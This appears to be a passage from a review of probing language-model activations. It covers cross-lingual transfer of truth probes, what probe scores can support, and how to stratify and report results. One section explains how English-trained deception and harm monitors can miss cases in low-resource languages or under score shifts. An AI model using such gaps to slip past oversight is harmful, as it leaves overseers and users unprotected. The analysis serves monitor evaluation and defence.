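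In the layer of Qwen2.5 7B where transfer worked best, a probe trained on English classified 89% of English questions correctly and 79% of Khmer ones. Every probe did worst on Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer lost the least accuracy when tested on other languages.

A drop in accuracy can have a simple cause. Suppose the activations for Khmer questions are the same as those for their English versions, except that a fixed vector c is added to all of them. The English probe then gives a Khmer question the score

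w · (h + c) + b = (w · h + b) + w · c

so every score changes by the same amount. If true assumptions score about 1 in English, false ones score about −1 and w · c is −2, their scores in Khmer are about −1 and −3. The probe calls every Khmer question false and has an accuracy of 0.5, although it still ranks them perfectly and has an AUROC of 1.

Xiao and colleagues tested for such a shift by moving the activations of each language so that their average matched that of the probe's own language. This needs no labels in the new language, and it recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also tried a more flexible correction, a table of weights W fitted on translated questions to turn one language's activations into another's:

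A(English) ≈ A(Khmer) · W

With this correction, probes did almost as well on other languages as on their own.

The two corrections support different conclusions. Moving the average leaves all directions unchanged, so its success suggests that the languages share much of the direction. The table W can rotate and stretch the activations, so it could map one direction onto another even if the two had nothing in common. Its success shows that the information is linearly readable in Khmer, but not that the model represents it the same way in Khmer and English.

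Judging the models by their answers would have given a much worse impression of what they represent. Qwen2.5 7B correctly handled 31% of the questions with false assumptions when asked in English, 8% in Khmer and less than 1% in Lao.

Xiao and colleagues also plotted activations for ordinary true and false statements in eight languages and found that a single flat boundary separated the true from the false fairly well. But Qwen and Llama both officially support all eight languages, which don't include Khmer or Lao. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports a larger problem with a score that doesn't use a probe but compares how likely a claim is under a factual and a non-factual condition. The score works reliably in English but much less well in lower-resource languages.

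A detector that Datta and colleagues trained only on English answers also did badly in the other languages. Training one on all the languages together largely closed the gap, but this required labelled examples in each language, which Xiao and colleagues' corrections did not.

### Arabic and English

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (July 2026) tested transfer between English and Arabic in both directions. They asked six models the same 772 questions in both languages, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and trained a detector on about three quarters of them. The table gives the detector's AUROC on the rest.

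| Model | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SILMA 9B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Detectors trained and tested in Arabic worked about as well as those trained and tested in English, and in four models they scored higher. Someone who tested only transfer from English would have concluded that SILMA's activations contain no usable signal in Arabic, but a detector trained in Arabic reached 0.79.

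Transfer was worst in ALLaM and SILMA, the two models built with Arabic in mind. Evidently, more training text in a language doesn't guarantee that a detector trained on English will work in it. Alansari and colleagues say that transfer lowered performance in every model, but Phi-4-mini's English detector did as well in Arabic as its Arabic one. The test had fewer than 200 questions, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

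The experiment is only indirect evidence about a shared truth direction, because the detector was a small neural network that took summaries as input, such as how much the activation changes from layer to layer and how confident the model is in each token. Alansari and colleagues also rescaled these inputs separately in each language, which removes simple shifts between languages, so those shifts don't explain the failures that remain.

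### Hindi mixed with English

Many people in India write to chatbots in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026), linear probes trained on Hindi or English answers predicted, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.99, which Hinglish answers were right. The models, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions about a short passage. Singh made the Hinglish text artificially by replacing some content words, such as nouns and verbs, in 2,242 Hindi items with English ones.

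When tested on Hinglish, probes trained on Hindi did better than those trained on English in all six comparisons. On average, they also scored about 0.01 higher than probes trained on Hinglish itself. This is less surprising given that each Hinglish item is an altered version of a Hindi one, and the Hindi probes trained on all the Hindi items. Their training data therefore included nearly every test question in another form, whereas the Hinglish probes were tested on new questions. A fair comparison would leave the Hindi version of each test question out of the training data.

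The labels are another weakness. Singh counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the expected one. Mistral got 61% of the English questions right but only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi ones, even though the passages contained the answers. With so few correct answers, each one can change the AUROC by up to 0.06. Some of the Hindi answers marked wrong may also have been correct but in English, so they shared no words with the expected answer. Datta and colleagues found that models often answered in English when asked in another language, and wrote prompts to prevent it. Singh's probes could therefore have partly detected which language the model was about to answer in.

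The results show that the probes still detect a signal when English words are mixed in. It is less clear whether that signal represents truth, and text written by Hinglish speakers would be a harder test.

### Distance between languages

Researchers often explain poor transfer by how different two languages are. In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) tested this explanation in October 2026 on a grammatical property, subject-verb agreement, using XGLM 1.7B, a multilingual model with open weights. For each of 17 languages, Rahbar trained a linear probe on at most 180 sentence pairs, each with one correct sentence and one with an agreement error, then applied the probe to the other 16.

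Across the 272 combinations, the correlation between transfer accuracy and syntactic distance was −0.66, so probes transferred worse between more distant languages. But four of the probes didn't work even in their own language, scoring 0.375 for Hindi, 0.433 for Urdu, 0.493 for Turkish and 0.497 for Arabic. Without these languages, the correlation weakened to −0.47, and the share of variance explained by distance fell from 43% to 22%.

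The four dropped languages are among the five most distant from the rest, and removing extreme cases usually weakens a correlation, so the weaker correlation doesn't prove that failed probes caused half of the pattern. Only three other ways of dropping four languages narrow the range of distances as much, and they gave correlations of −0.33, −0.46 and −0.48. With 13 languages left, the uncertainty range runs from −0.77 to +0.18. Rahbar concludes that this design can't separate the effect of distance from that of unreliable probes.

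The amount of text doesn't explain the four failures well. Arabic and Turkish have much more text than Basque, yet Basque's probe scored 0.755 with slightly fewer training examples than the others. Splitting pairs between the training and test sets can't explain Hindi's 0.375 either, since Rahbar kept each pair together. Some other feature must have indicated one label in the training sentences and the opposite label in the test sentences.

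A probe that scores at chance can still have found a useful direction. Rahbar added each language's own direction to the activations, and in 16 of the 17 languages this raised the model's preference for the correct sentence more than adding random directions did. Those 16 must include at least three of the four languages whose probes failed. The probes used here were trained on all the sentences, so the comparison with their test scores isn't exact.

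Li and colleagues also compared the directions of probes for different languages. On a second dataset, of opinions about hotels, the German and French probes for Qwen 1.8B had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the English probe in most layers, while the Tamil, Telugu and Oriya probes stayed below 0.3. If a probe has learned mostly noise, its direction will be nearly perpendicular to any other, so low similarity is evidence of separate truth directions only if both probes work in their own languages.

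### Evidence for a shared direction

The strongest transfer result comes from *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026). Nyoma trained a linear probe to tell when Qwen2.5 1.5B was lying about capital cities in English. The probe separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.0. The result was the same after Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts to match the lying ones.

All four are high-resource languages, and three of them, Russian, Spanish and German, were also among Li and colleagues' better performers in the larger models. The result is therefore weak evidence about Khmer or Twi. The prompts could also explain the perfect score. Nyoma elicited lies by asking the model to play a game of fiction, but used plain questions for the honest answers. A probe could detect the game instead of the lie in any language the model understands. Nyoma raises this concern about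 a related experiment and found that probes still worked reasonably well with a different kind of lying prompt, but tested this across models, not languages.

*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) gives causal evidence that models share a representation of negation across languages. The researchers extracted a direction for negation from English sentences, then added it to or removed it from activations in four languages, including English. Adding it made the model treat a sentence as negated in 48% to 100% of cases, and removing it had the opposite effect in 77% to 99%. In three of the models, including Gemma 3 12B, the success rate in the languages other than English was at least 88%. This is relevant to truth probes because they have to handle negation, but words for "not" are among the most common in any language, so a model can learn them from far less text than it needs to learn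 the location of a small town.

These findings are compatible with the failures in Khmer and Arabic. Models probably share some directions across languages, and these are easiest to find when the languages have plenty of text and the property is common. The studies that report near-perfect transfer have mostly tested such cases.

### Safety monitors trained in English

A safety monitor is a detector that runs while people use a model and flags signs of deception or harmful requests. Developers need few resources to build one from a probe, but the research behind such probes mainly uses English. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) develops probes for different types of deception, but it uses only English and leaves other languages as an open question.

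*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, August 2026) examined whether the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in English does the same in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It mostly did not, though it partly did for Swahili in a Llama model. Native speakers corrected the translations and also wrote versions that fitted local culture, so poor translation is a less likely cause of the failure than in the earlier work.

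Oppong and colleagues call the models' safety training superficial in these languages. But the models might represent harm in Twi along a separate direction, so their comparison with the English direction is better evidence about English monitors than about the models. The distinction matters little to someone relying on an English monitor, which would miss the request either way.

An English monitor can also fail when the direction does transfer. A monitor raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, and a constant shift between languages, like the one in the Khmer example, moves every score relative to that threshold. Depending on the sign of the shift, the monitor would flag nearly everything in the new language or nearly nothing. An AUROC calculated within that language would not reveal either problem. Developers would have to measure missed cases and false alarms at the threshold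 they use, on examples checked by speakers of the language.

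## Which claims a probe score supports

Researchers may conclude from the same probe score that a model encodes latitude, that it has a map of the world, or that a similar probe could monitor a chatbot. These claims need different evidence, and a probe's failure on a group with little data weakens some of them far more than others.

### Five claims

| Claim | Example | What it requires of sparse groups |
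|---|---|---|
| The model represents the property somewhere | Some layer encodes the latitude of French towns | Nothing |
| The model represents it across the whole domain | The model encodes the latitude of places worldwide | The probe succeeds in each group |
| The representation has a certain structure | The model has a map, not a list of countries | The probe tells towns apart within countries that have little text |
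| The model uses the representation | The model's answers about distances depend on its map | Changing the activations for items in these groups changes the answers |
| The probe works as a monitor | The probe will catch false statements in a deployed chatbot | Misses and false alarms stay acceptable in every group that users ask about |

The claims are partly independent. A monitor that detects only how familiar a statement is, not whether it is true, may work well as long as people ask about familiar topics. A direction can separate true from false statements perfectly in a second language and still fail as a monitor there because all the scores have shifted past the alarm threshold.

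Papers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the internal workings of models. They used Judea Pearl's scale, which runs from correlations, through the effects of interventions, to what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. A probe provides evidence of correlation only. About half of the claims could be read as higher on the scale than their evidence. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which Joshi and colleagues treat as a strong causal claim and many researchers use loosely. They also found that papers often extend a result from one dataset to untested inputs.

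### The argument in premises

Probing papers usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. The probe predicts the property for items that were not in its training set.
2. Those items stand for the whole domain.
3. No simpler source of information explains the success.
4. Therefore, the model represents the property.

The main question for an existence claim is whether the probe's success is real or due to chance. It is usually real when a well-documented group supplies thousands of test items. For a sparse group, a researcher may have only 20 items and can search every layer for a good score. A probe that guesses at random whether statements are true gets at least 15 out of 20 right about 2% of the time. If the researcher tried 32 layers and they were independent, the chance of at least one such score would be 49%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real chance is lower,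 but probably still well above 2%. Barenholtz avoided this problem by choosing the layer using items that were not in the final test.

A claim about the whole domain also needs test items that represent it. Belinkov points out that researchers can only probe for properties they have defined in advance, so they usually rely on existing labelled datasets, many of them only in English. Sparse groups are therefore often missing from the test.

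A monitor needs to work on whatever users type, which nobody can list in advance. Joshi and colleagues explain that probes can fail on new kinds of input because several properties may fit the training data equally well, and a probe's score on similar data can't be used to tell which one it has learned. If a truth probe has learned to detect familiarity instead, the difference may appear only when someone asks about a subject that few websites cover.

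Sorting places by country is enough for a high R², so claims about structure depend most on ruling out simpler sources. To measure how much of a probe's success depends on information that static word embeddings share, Barenholtz used a linear map to predict Llama 2 7B's activations from the embeddings, subtracted the predictions and trained a new probe on the remainder. The subtraction removed a third or less of the activations' variance, but R² for places fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the embedding. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference. This overlap doesn't prove that the model lacks a map, because a map and a set of word associations would both contain each country's rough position.

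A probe may also succeed on a sparse group for a simpler reason that doesn't apply elsewhere. The activation for Lyon could encode its position relative to Grenoble, while the activation for a village in Burkina Faso encodes only that the name looks West African. A probe could then place both in the right part of the world, but only the result for Lyon would be evidence of a map. Barenholtz proposes testing places whose names suggest the wrong location. Trelew, an Argentine town with a Welsh name, would be a good example.

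The argument has no premise about whether the model uses the property, so its conclusion holds only in a weak sense of "represents". Joshi and colleagues would accept that a probe shows that a property can be decoded from a layer, but not that the model represents it there.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for when a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

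Harding defines information as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before seeing the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss sets an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. Suppose half the statements in a test are true, so H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe has a loss of 0.1 bits on the 95% of statements that are about well-known subjects. On the other 5% it can only guess, so its loss there is the full 1 bit. The average is 0.145, which means that the activations carry at least 0.855 bits of information. If the probe did equally well on every statement, the figure would be 0.9. Both would pass any reasonable threshold, so a model can meet this criterion for the whole test set even if its activations carry no information about the sparse group.

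Harding tests whether a model uses a property on each input separately. A researcher changes an activation so that probes for the property become less certain while probes for other properties keep their predictions, then checks whether the model's output gets worse. If the probes are already completely uncertain about a town's location, the intervention can't make them less certain, so the test can't show that the model uses the location. An effect averaged over a dataset could come entirely from famous items, so showing that the model uses a property in a sparse group requires interventions on items from that group.

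Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from having no representation of it. An activation misrepresents a property if the activations in general carry information about it and moving this one towards the true value would improve the model's output. Whether a model misrepresents the location of a village it has never read about therefore depends on the domain. If the domain is places worldwide, the activations do carry information about location, so the village's location counts as misrepresented. If the domain is the villages of one sparse region, the activations may carry no such information, in which case the model has no representation of their locations.

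*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to defining representation relative to a task, because the resulting claims are less general and so explain less. This is a drawback in a theory of representation, but it is mostly an advantage when judging a probe score, because researchers have to specify the inputs to which their claim applies. The paper also argues that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success in a limited domain. For example, a map that is accurate only in Europe would be good enough for questions about Europe, so correct answers to those questions are weak evidence that the rest of the map is accurate.

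### Accuracy and coherence

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give four criteria for deciding when a representation of truth is enough like a belief to be called one: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A model can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Their use criterion is close to Harding's, but they consider it harder to test for truth than for grammar. Both an honest model and a deceptive one would do better with true beliefs, so a change in the output is difficult to interpret without knowing what the model is doing.

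They require accuracy only on statements that the model should have learned. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one would start with whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. But they warn that for settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or true and accepted by most Westerners. These properties differ from truth mainly where text is scarce. Testing only well-known facts is therefore fair to the model, but it leaves out the statements that could show which property the probe detects.

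A probe is coherent if its results are logically consistent. It should give the same verdict on two wordings of a statement, and its probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. Researchers can check this without knowing whether the statements are true, so they could test coherence on statements about a village with no reliable records. But passing would be weak evidence, because a probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 also passes the negation test.

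### Uniformity

Uniformity requires a model to represent truth in the same way across different subjects, so that a single method of decoding works for all of them. If the same direction marks true statements about cities and false statements about numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two methods. In the simplest case, uniformity means that one set of weights w and one constant b give the right answer in every domain:

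w · h + b > 0 for true statements, and < 0 for false ones

Separate probes for each domain, each with its own w and b, could score just as well on average even if the model were not uniform in this sense.

Uniformity matters most for sparse groups because researchers may have no labelled examples from them. If a representation is uniform, researchers can train a probe on well-documented subjects and use it to read the model's beliefs about subjects where nobody has checked the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this very valuable because it would let people monitor a model in new contexts. But the evidence for uniformity has to come from domains with labels, and extending it to a domain without them assumes that a lack of text doesn't change how the model represents truth.

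Their standard is practical and allows methods more complicated than a single direction. If truth appeared in later layers for more complex sentences, and researchers could predict which layer to use, the method as a whole could still be uniform. Xiao and colleagues corrected probes for Khmer by moving each language's activations to a common average. By the same reasoning, this method would count as uniform if it worked in every language. A probe trained separately on labelled examples from each language would not count as uniform.

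Poulis and colleagues found evidence both for and against a single direction that separates true from false statements across subjects. In layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on simple sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" also separated true from false statements about cities, including negated ones and pairs of facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96. But city probes failed on the counting tasks, which is evidence against uniformity even within one subject. Missing facts are an unlikely explanation, because those tasks needed only the same knowledge of where cities are. The experiments did not compare famous cities with obscure ones, so it remains unknown whether the direction also works for facts that were rare in the training data.

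A model may share one representation of truth across two groups even when probes find a different direction for each. Joshi and colleagues point out that a concept may occupy several dimensions. Probes trained on different datasets can then find different directions, each capturing part of the same representation. This could happen with a probe trained on famous cities and one trained on villages. The city probe would still be a poor monitor for claims about villages if it missed the part of the representation that the model uses for them.

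### Whether one region is enough

A defender of probing could answer that failures in sparse groups don't matter because an existence claim needs only one success. For example, a model with an accurate map of France has a map, even if it doesn't have an accurate one of Burkina Faso.

It is correct to limit a claim to the one region a probe was tested on, and doing so protects many probing results from the objection that their data are unrepresentative, but it also makes them much less informative. No failure in another region could count against such a claim, so the claim gives no reason to expect success there. Supporting it also requires ruling out simpler sources of a high score within that region, where sorting places into countries isn't enough to produce one.

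Titles such as *Language Models Represent Space and Time* allow exceptions, as "birds fly" does, so a reader can't tell how many failures would make the claim false. "Llama 2 70B encodes the approximate positions of places that have many Wikipedia readers" would be a less catchy title, but a reader would know which failures count against it.

### Whether ignorance of rare facts is a defect

Another objection is that a model can represent truth without having learned every fact. A person who has never heard of Bissau still has beliefs, and a truth probe may fail on statements about Bissau only because the model hasn't learned about the city. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion supports this objection, since it excludes facts that the model couldn't be expected to have learned.

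The objection holds for claims about how a model represents the truth of facts it has learned. However, it requires evidence from outside the probe that the model doesn't know the facts in question, because otherwise any probe failure could be blamed on ignorance. Such evidence is becoming harder to find for strong models. Calderon and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts in their test, so ignorance could explain few of those models' failures on similar facts. A model may also lack a linear representation without being ignorant of the facts, as OLMo-7B's mostly correct answers about stars and constellations showed.

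The objection fails for claims about places and dates. A model that never learned where a village is does not represent its location, which contradicts the claim that the model represents the locations of places worldwide. The objection doesn't excuse a monitor that misses false statements about Guinea-Bissau either, because people there are no better off if the monitor missed them because the model never learned the facts.

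### Whether larger models will close the gaps

The results on places and truth come mostly from models that are weak by current standards. Larger models have learned more rare facts, so one might expect the gaps between groups to disappear even if researchers don't change how they test probes.

The evidence on stored facts supports this expectation, since Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all of even the rare facts in the test by Calderon and colleagues. But it recalled about 60% of the rare facts and 84% of the popular ones, counting facts it had not encoded as failures. If it had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones and recalled the same share of those it encoded, the 60% would have risen only to 63%, which would close about 3 points of the 24-point gap. Similarly, as the smaller Gemma 3 models increased in size, more of their errors came from facts they had encoded but couldn't recall.

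The way a probe reads a model could limit how much scale helps the probe. A probe that reads a town's name by itself gets none of the context that the test for encoding supplied, so its task is closer to answering a direct question. It also reads the activation before the model has done any reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro recovered many of the rare facts by reasoning. A larger model could store a village's location without representing it in the activation for the village's name. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the possibility is a reason not to infer probe scores from the number of facts a model has stored.

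Outsiders can't settle the question for the leading closed models, because probing requires access to activations and the developers don't publish the weights. Calderon and colleagues relied on questions and answers for this reason. Results from open models are the best substitute, but Belinkov cites earlier researchers who accepted that their conclusions applied only to the trained models they had tested. The developers of closed models could run the same probes.

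Scale also changes which groups are sparse. Every fact in the test came from Wikipedia, so even the least-viewed pages were about subjects with their own article, which many villages lack. As models learn what is on the obscure pages, a claim about places worldwide will depend increasingly on how well probes do on villages without articles. Existing datasets can't test that because they draw their places from Wikipedia.

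## How to stratify and report probe results

To claim that a probe works on obscure villages, a researcher has to score it separately on those villages. This practice, called disaggregated evaluation, predates the probing of large language models.

### Origins in disaggregated evaluation

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish each model with a one- or two-page summary that breaks its scores down by group and gives a confidence interval for each. As a precedent, they cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which began requiring clinical trial results by age, race and gender in 1998. They also wanted scores for combinations of groups. When a smile classifier they tested labeled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for the other groups. They also asked developers to name groups that probably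 matter but lack test data.

Sometimes nobody has labelled the group that matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who had already been treated.

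*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst. A network that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds had 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on squared weights, the kind that ridge probes use, average accuracy fell only to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. Someone choosing the penalty by average accuracy would hardly have noticed the drop in the worst group. Researchers still report both figures. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) gives 0.55 on average and 0.08 in the worst group for a standard model on income data.

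Newer reporting formats extend model cards to general-purpose models, which did not exist when Mitchell and colleagues wrote their guidance, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out. Reports on probes need further details because a probe's score also depends on the probe's own training set.

### A procedure for probes

1. Write down the claim, the strata, the score and the floor before looking at any results.
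2. Draw test items from every stratum, and keep items based on the same fact on the same side of the split between training and test sets.
3. For each stratum, report the number of training and test items, the number of countries or languages they come from, the score, its interval, a floor and, where possible, a ceiling.
4. Report the average over items, the average over strata and the worst stratum.
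5. Leave one whole group out of the probe's training set and report its score with and without that training data.
6. Limit the claim to the strata where the results support it.

The order matters because a researcher who has seen the results can move a boundary until a gap appears or disappears.

### Choosing the strata

Where the training corpus is open, researchers can define strata by counting. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar et al.) describes WIMBD, a set of tools for counting and search. The counting tools scan the whole corpus and tally languages, web domains, the most common phrases and so on. The search tool uses an index of where each word occurs, so a researcher can count a town's name without rereading terabytes of text.

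*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) used WIMBD to count pairs of adjectives in the Pile. WIMBD covers only the corpus as a whole, so the counts for earlier points in training required a separate procedure. Anyone who probes a partly trained model has the same problem. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) lists alternatives to WIMBD, including a search tool for the ROOTS corpus that also finds approximate matches. Approximate matching would help with towns whose names have several spellings.

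Mention counts range from a handful to millions, so bands that each span a factor of ten, such as 100 to 1,000 mentions, work well. An error of 20% or 30% in a count usually leaves a town in the same band.

When the training corpus is closed, a researcher can use proxies such as page views in the local language or counts from another model's open corpus. These proxies are more reliable for ranking places than for estimating how much text exists about each, so it is safer to divide the ranking into thirds or fifths than to choose a cut-off such as 1,000 views. Estimating frequency from the model's own representations would make the comparison circular.

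Density and region should be separate labels, because France has obscure villages and Nigeria has famous cities. But combining even a few labels can produce tiny groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 patients that contained 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Researchers should therefore combine only the labels their claim requires.

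### Intervals for small strata

Suppose a truth probe classifies 70% of a stratum's test statements correctly. If the statements are independent, an accuracy of p on n items has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For 40 statements that is 1.96 × √(0.21/40), or about ±0.14, so the true accuracy could easily be 0.60 or 0.80. For 400 statements it is about ±0.045. Halving the interval takes four times as many items.

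Even ±0.14 is slightly optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that 95% intervals from this formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. If a probe gets all 40 statements right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

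[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. It runs from 0.55 to 0.82 for 28 correct answers out of 40, and from 0.91 to 1 for 40 out of 40.

### Resampling whole countries or languages

These formulas assume independent items, but a probe that misplaces one town in Chad will probably misplace others there. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how much this matters for Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 after allowing for the grouping. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in many languages, the correction nearly doubled the standard error. Truth statements translated into ten languages need the same correction.

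If every group contributes m items, grouping multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between groups. Suppose 400 statements come from 10 countries and ρ is 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 39 × 0.1, or 4.9, times as large, and the interval widens from ±0.045 to ±0.10. Even an unlimited number of statements from the same 10 countries could not bring it below ±0.09. Spreading the 400 statements over 40 countries would reduce it to ±0.06.

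For scores without a simple interval formula, such as R² or AUROC, a researcher can resample whole countries. The researcher draws as many countries as the test contains, allowing repeats, and computes the score on all their items. The middle 95% of the scores from 1,000 draws forms the interval. Garg used this method for songs, films and books, resampling creators instead of single titles.

Resampling needs a fair number of groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested it on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time when the problems came from 10 templates, 53% when they came from 2 software projects, and never when they came from one. Probing studies of low-resource languages often cover fewer than ten languages.

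Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other data and multiplying the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For simple accuracy, the wider intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time on the tests with few groups. A probing researcher could estimate ρ from an earlier model's results on the same countries, but Qiu warns that ρ varies between models.

Resampling countries is appropriate when the tested countries represent a larger set. If a stratum contains only 12 countries and the test covers all of them, the choice of countries adds no uncertainty. The formula Qiu uses multiplies the between-group part of the variance by 1 − t/T when a test covers t of T groups, so testing 10 of the 12 countries would leave one sixth of that part.

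### Partial pooling

Partial pooling makes estimates for small strata less noisy by drawing each one towards the average of similar strata. A common version gives a stratum's own score the weight

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

and the group average the weight 1 − w. Here τ² is the variance of the true scores between strata, and σ²/n is the sampling variance of this stratum's score.

Suppose a probe gets 4 of 10 statements about one country right, a score of 0.40, while similar countries average 0.70 and their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. If σ² is 0.21, the weight w on the country's own score is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.021), or 0.32, and the pooled estimate is 0.60. With the same score on 100 statements, w would be 0.83 and the estimate 0.45.

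Researchers should pool a poorly documented country's score with the scores of countries that have about the same amount of text. Pulling it towards a worldwide average could hide the failure they are looking for. Herlihy and colleagues address this with a regression that predicts each group's score from its attributes and includes terms for combinations of attributes, so a group with enough data can still depart from the pattern. Their estimates were considerably more accurate than scores calculated separately for each group, especially for small groups. A report should also give the raw score, because the pooled score depends on which countries the researcher considers similar.

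### Floors and ceilings

Strata also differ in how easy their items are. In October 2026, Garg proposed reading every probe score against a floor and a ceiling. Let T be the target, such as a latitude, I the full input that the model receives, and O a simpler description of that input, such as the spelling of a name. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

where E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains in the target once O is known. The floor is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling is the highest it could reach from I. The difference between them is the headroom, and a probe with a score of R² recovers this share of it:

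(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested the idea on small transformers that combine the results of several scientific studies, a task for which the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. The models had to infer how much the true effect varied from study to study. A probe for the studies' total precision had an R² of 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data with noisier studies. Noisier studies provide less information about the variation, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom between floor and ceiling on the familiar data and 82% on the noisier data, so the drop in R² does not indicate a worse representation.

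In a sparse stratum of place names, headroom can shrink both because state names in entries such as "Iowa's Dallas County" raise the floor and because names shared by many villages lower the ceiling. A gazetteer would allow a rough estimate of the ceiling. If latitudes in the stratum have a variance of 100, and the variance among places with the same name averages 20 over all items, the ceiling is 1 − 20/100, or 0.8.

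Researchers therefore have to calculate both limits separately for each stratum. The choice of floor also determines what a score above it means. When no single floor is the obvious choice, Garg recommends a series of increasingly informative ones. For places, these could be spelling, static word embeddings and the average position of the correct country.

### Published claims rechecked

Garg then computed floors for four groups of published claims, using only the text the models had received. The ceiling was exactly 1 for the board game Othello, and Garg set it to 1 elsewhere because there was no way to estimate it. The table adds to the results above for world places, New York and historical figures. It gives R² in the first three rows and accuracy in the others.

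| Property read by the probe | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of US places | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Date of headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Othello board as black or white, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board as black or white, nonlinear probe | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello board as mine or theirs, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
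| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Truth, from city statements to negated translations | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

The Othello rows concern a model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves. In Othello, a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Garg's floor uses who placed each disc and ignores all flips, yet it labels 80% of squares correctly. A linear probe for black and white does worse than this floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. But when the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe is almost perfect. Whether the model passes therefore depends on how the researcher words the property.

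To study truth, Garg used Marks and Tegmark's published lists of statements. A classifier given only the wording was near chance on most lists, but it reached 0.97 and 0.99 on the two lists of number comparisons, presumably because a sentence that starts with a large number followed by "is larger than" is usually true. High accuracy within those two lists is therefore weak evidence of a truth direction.

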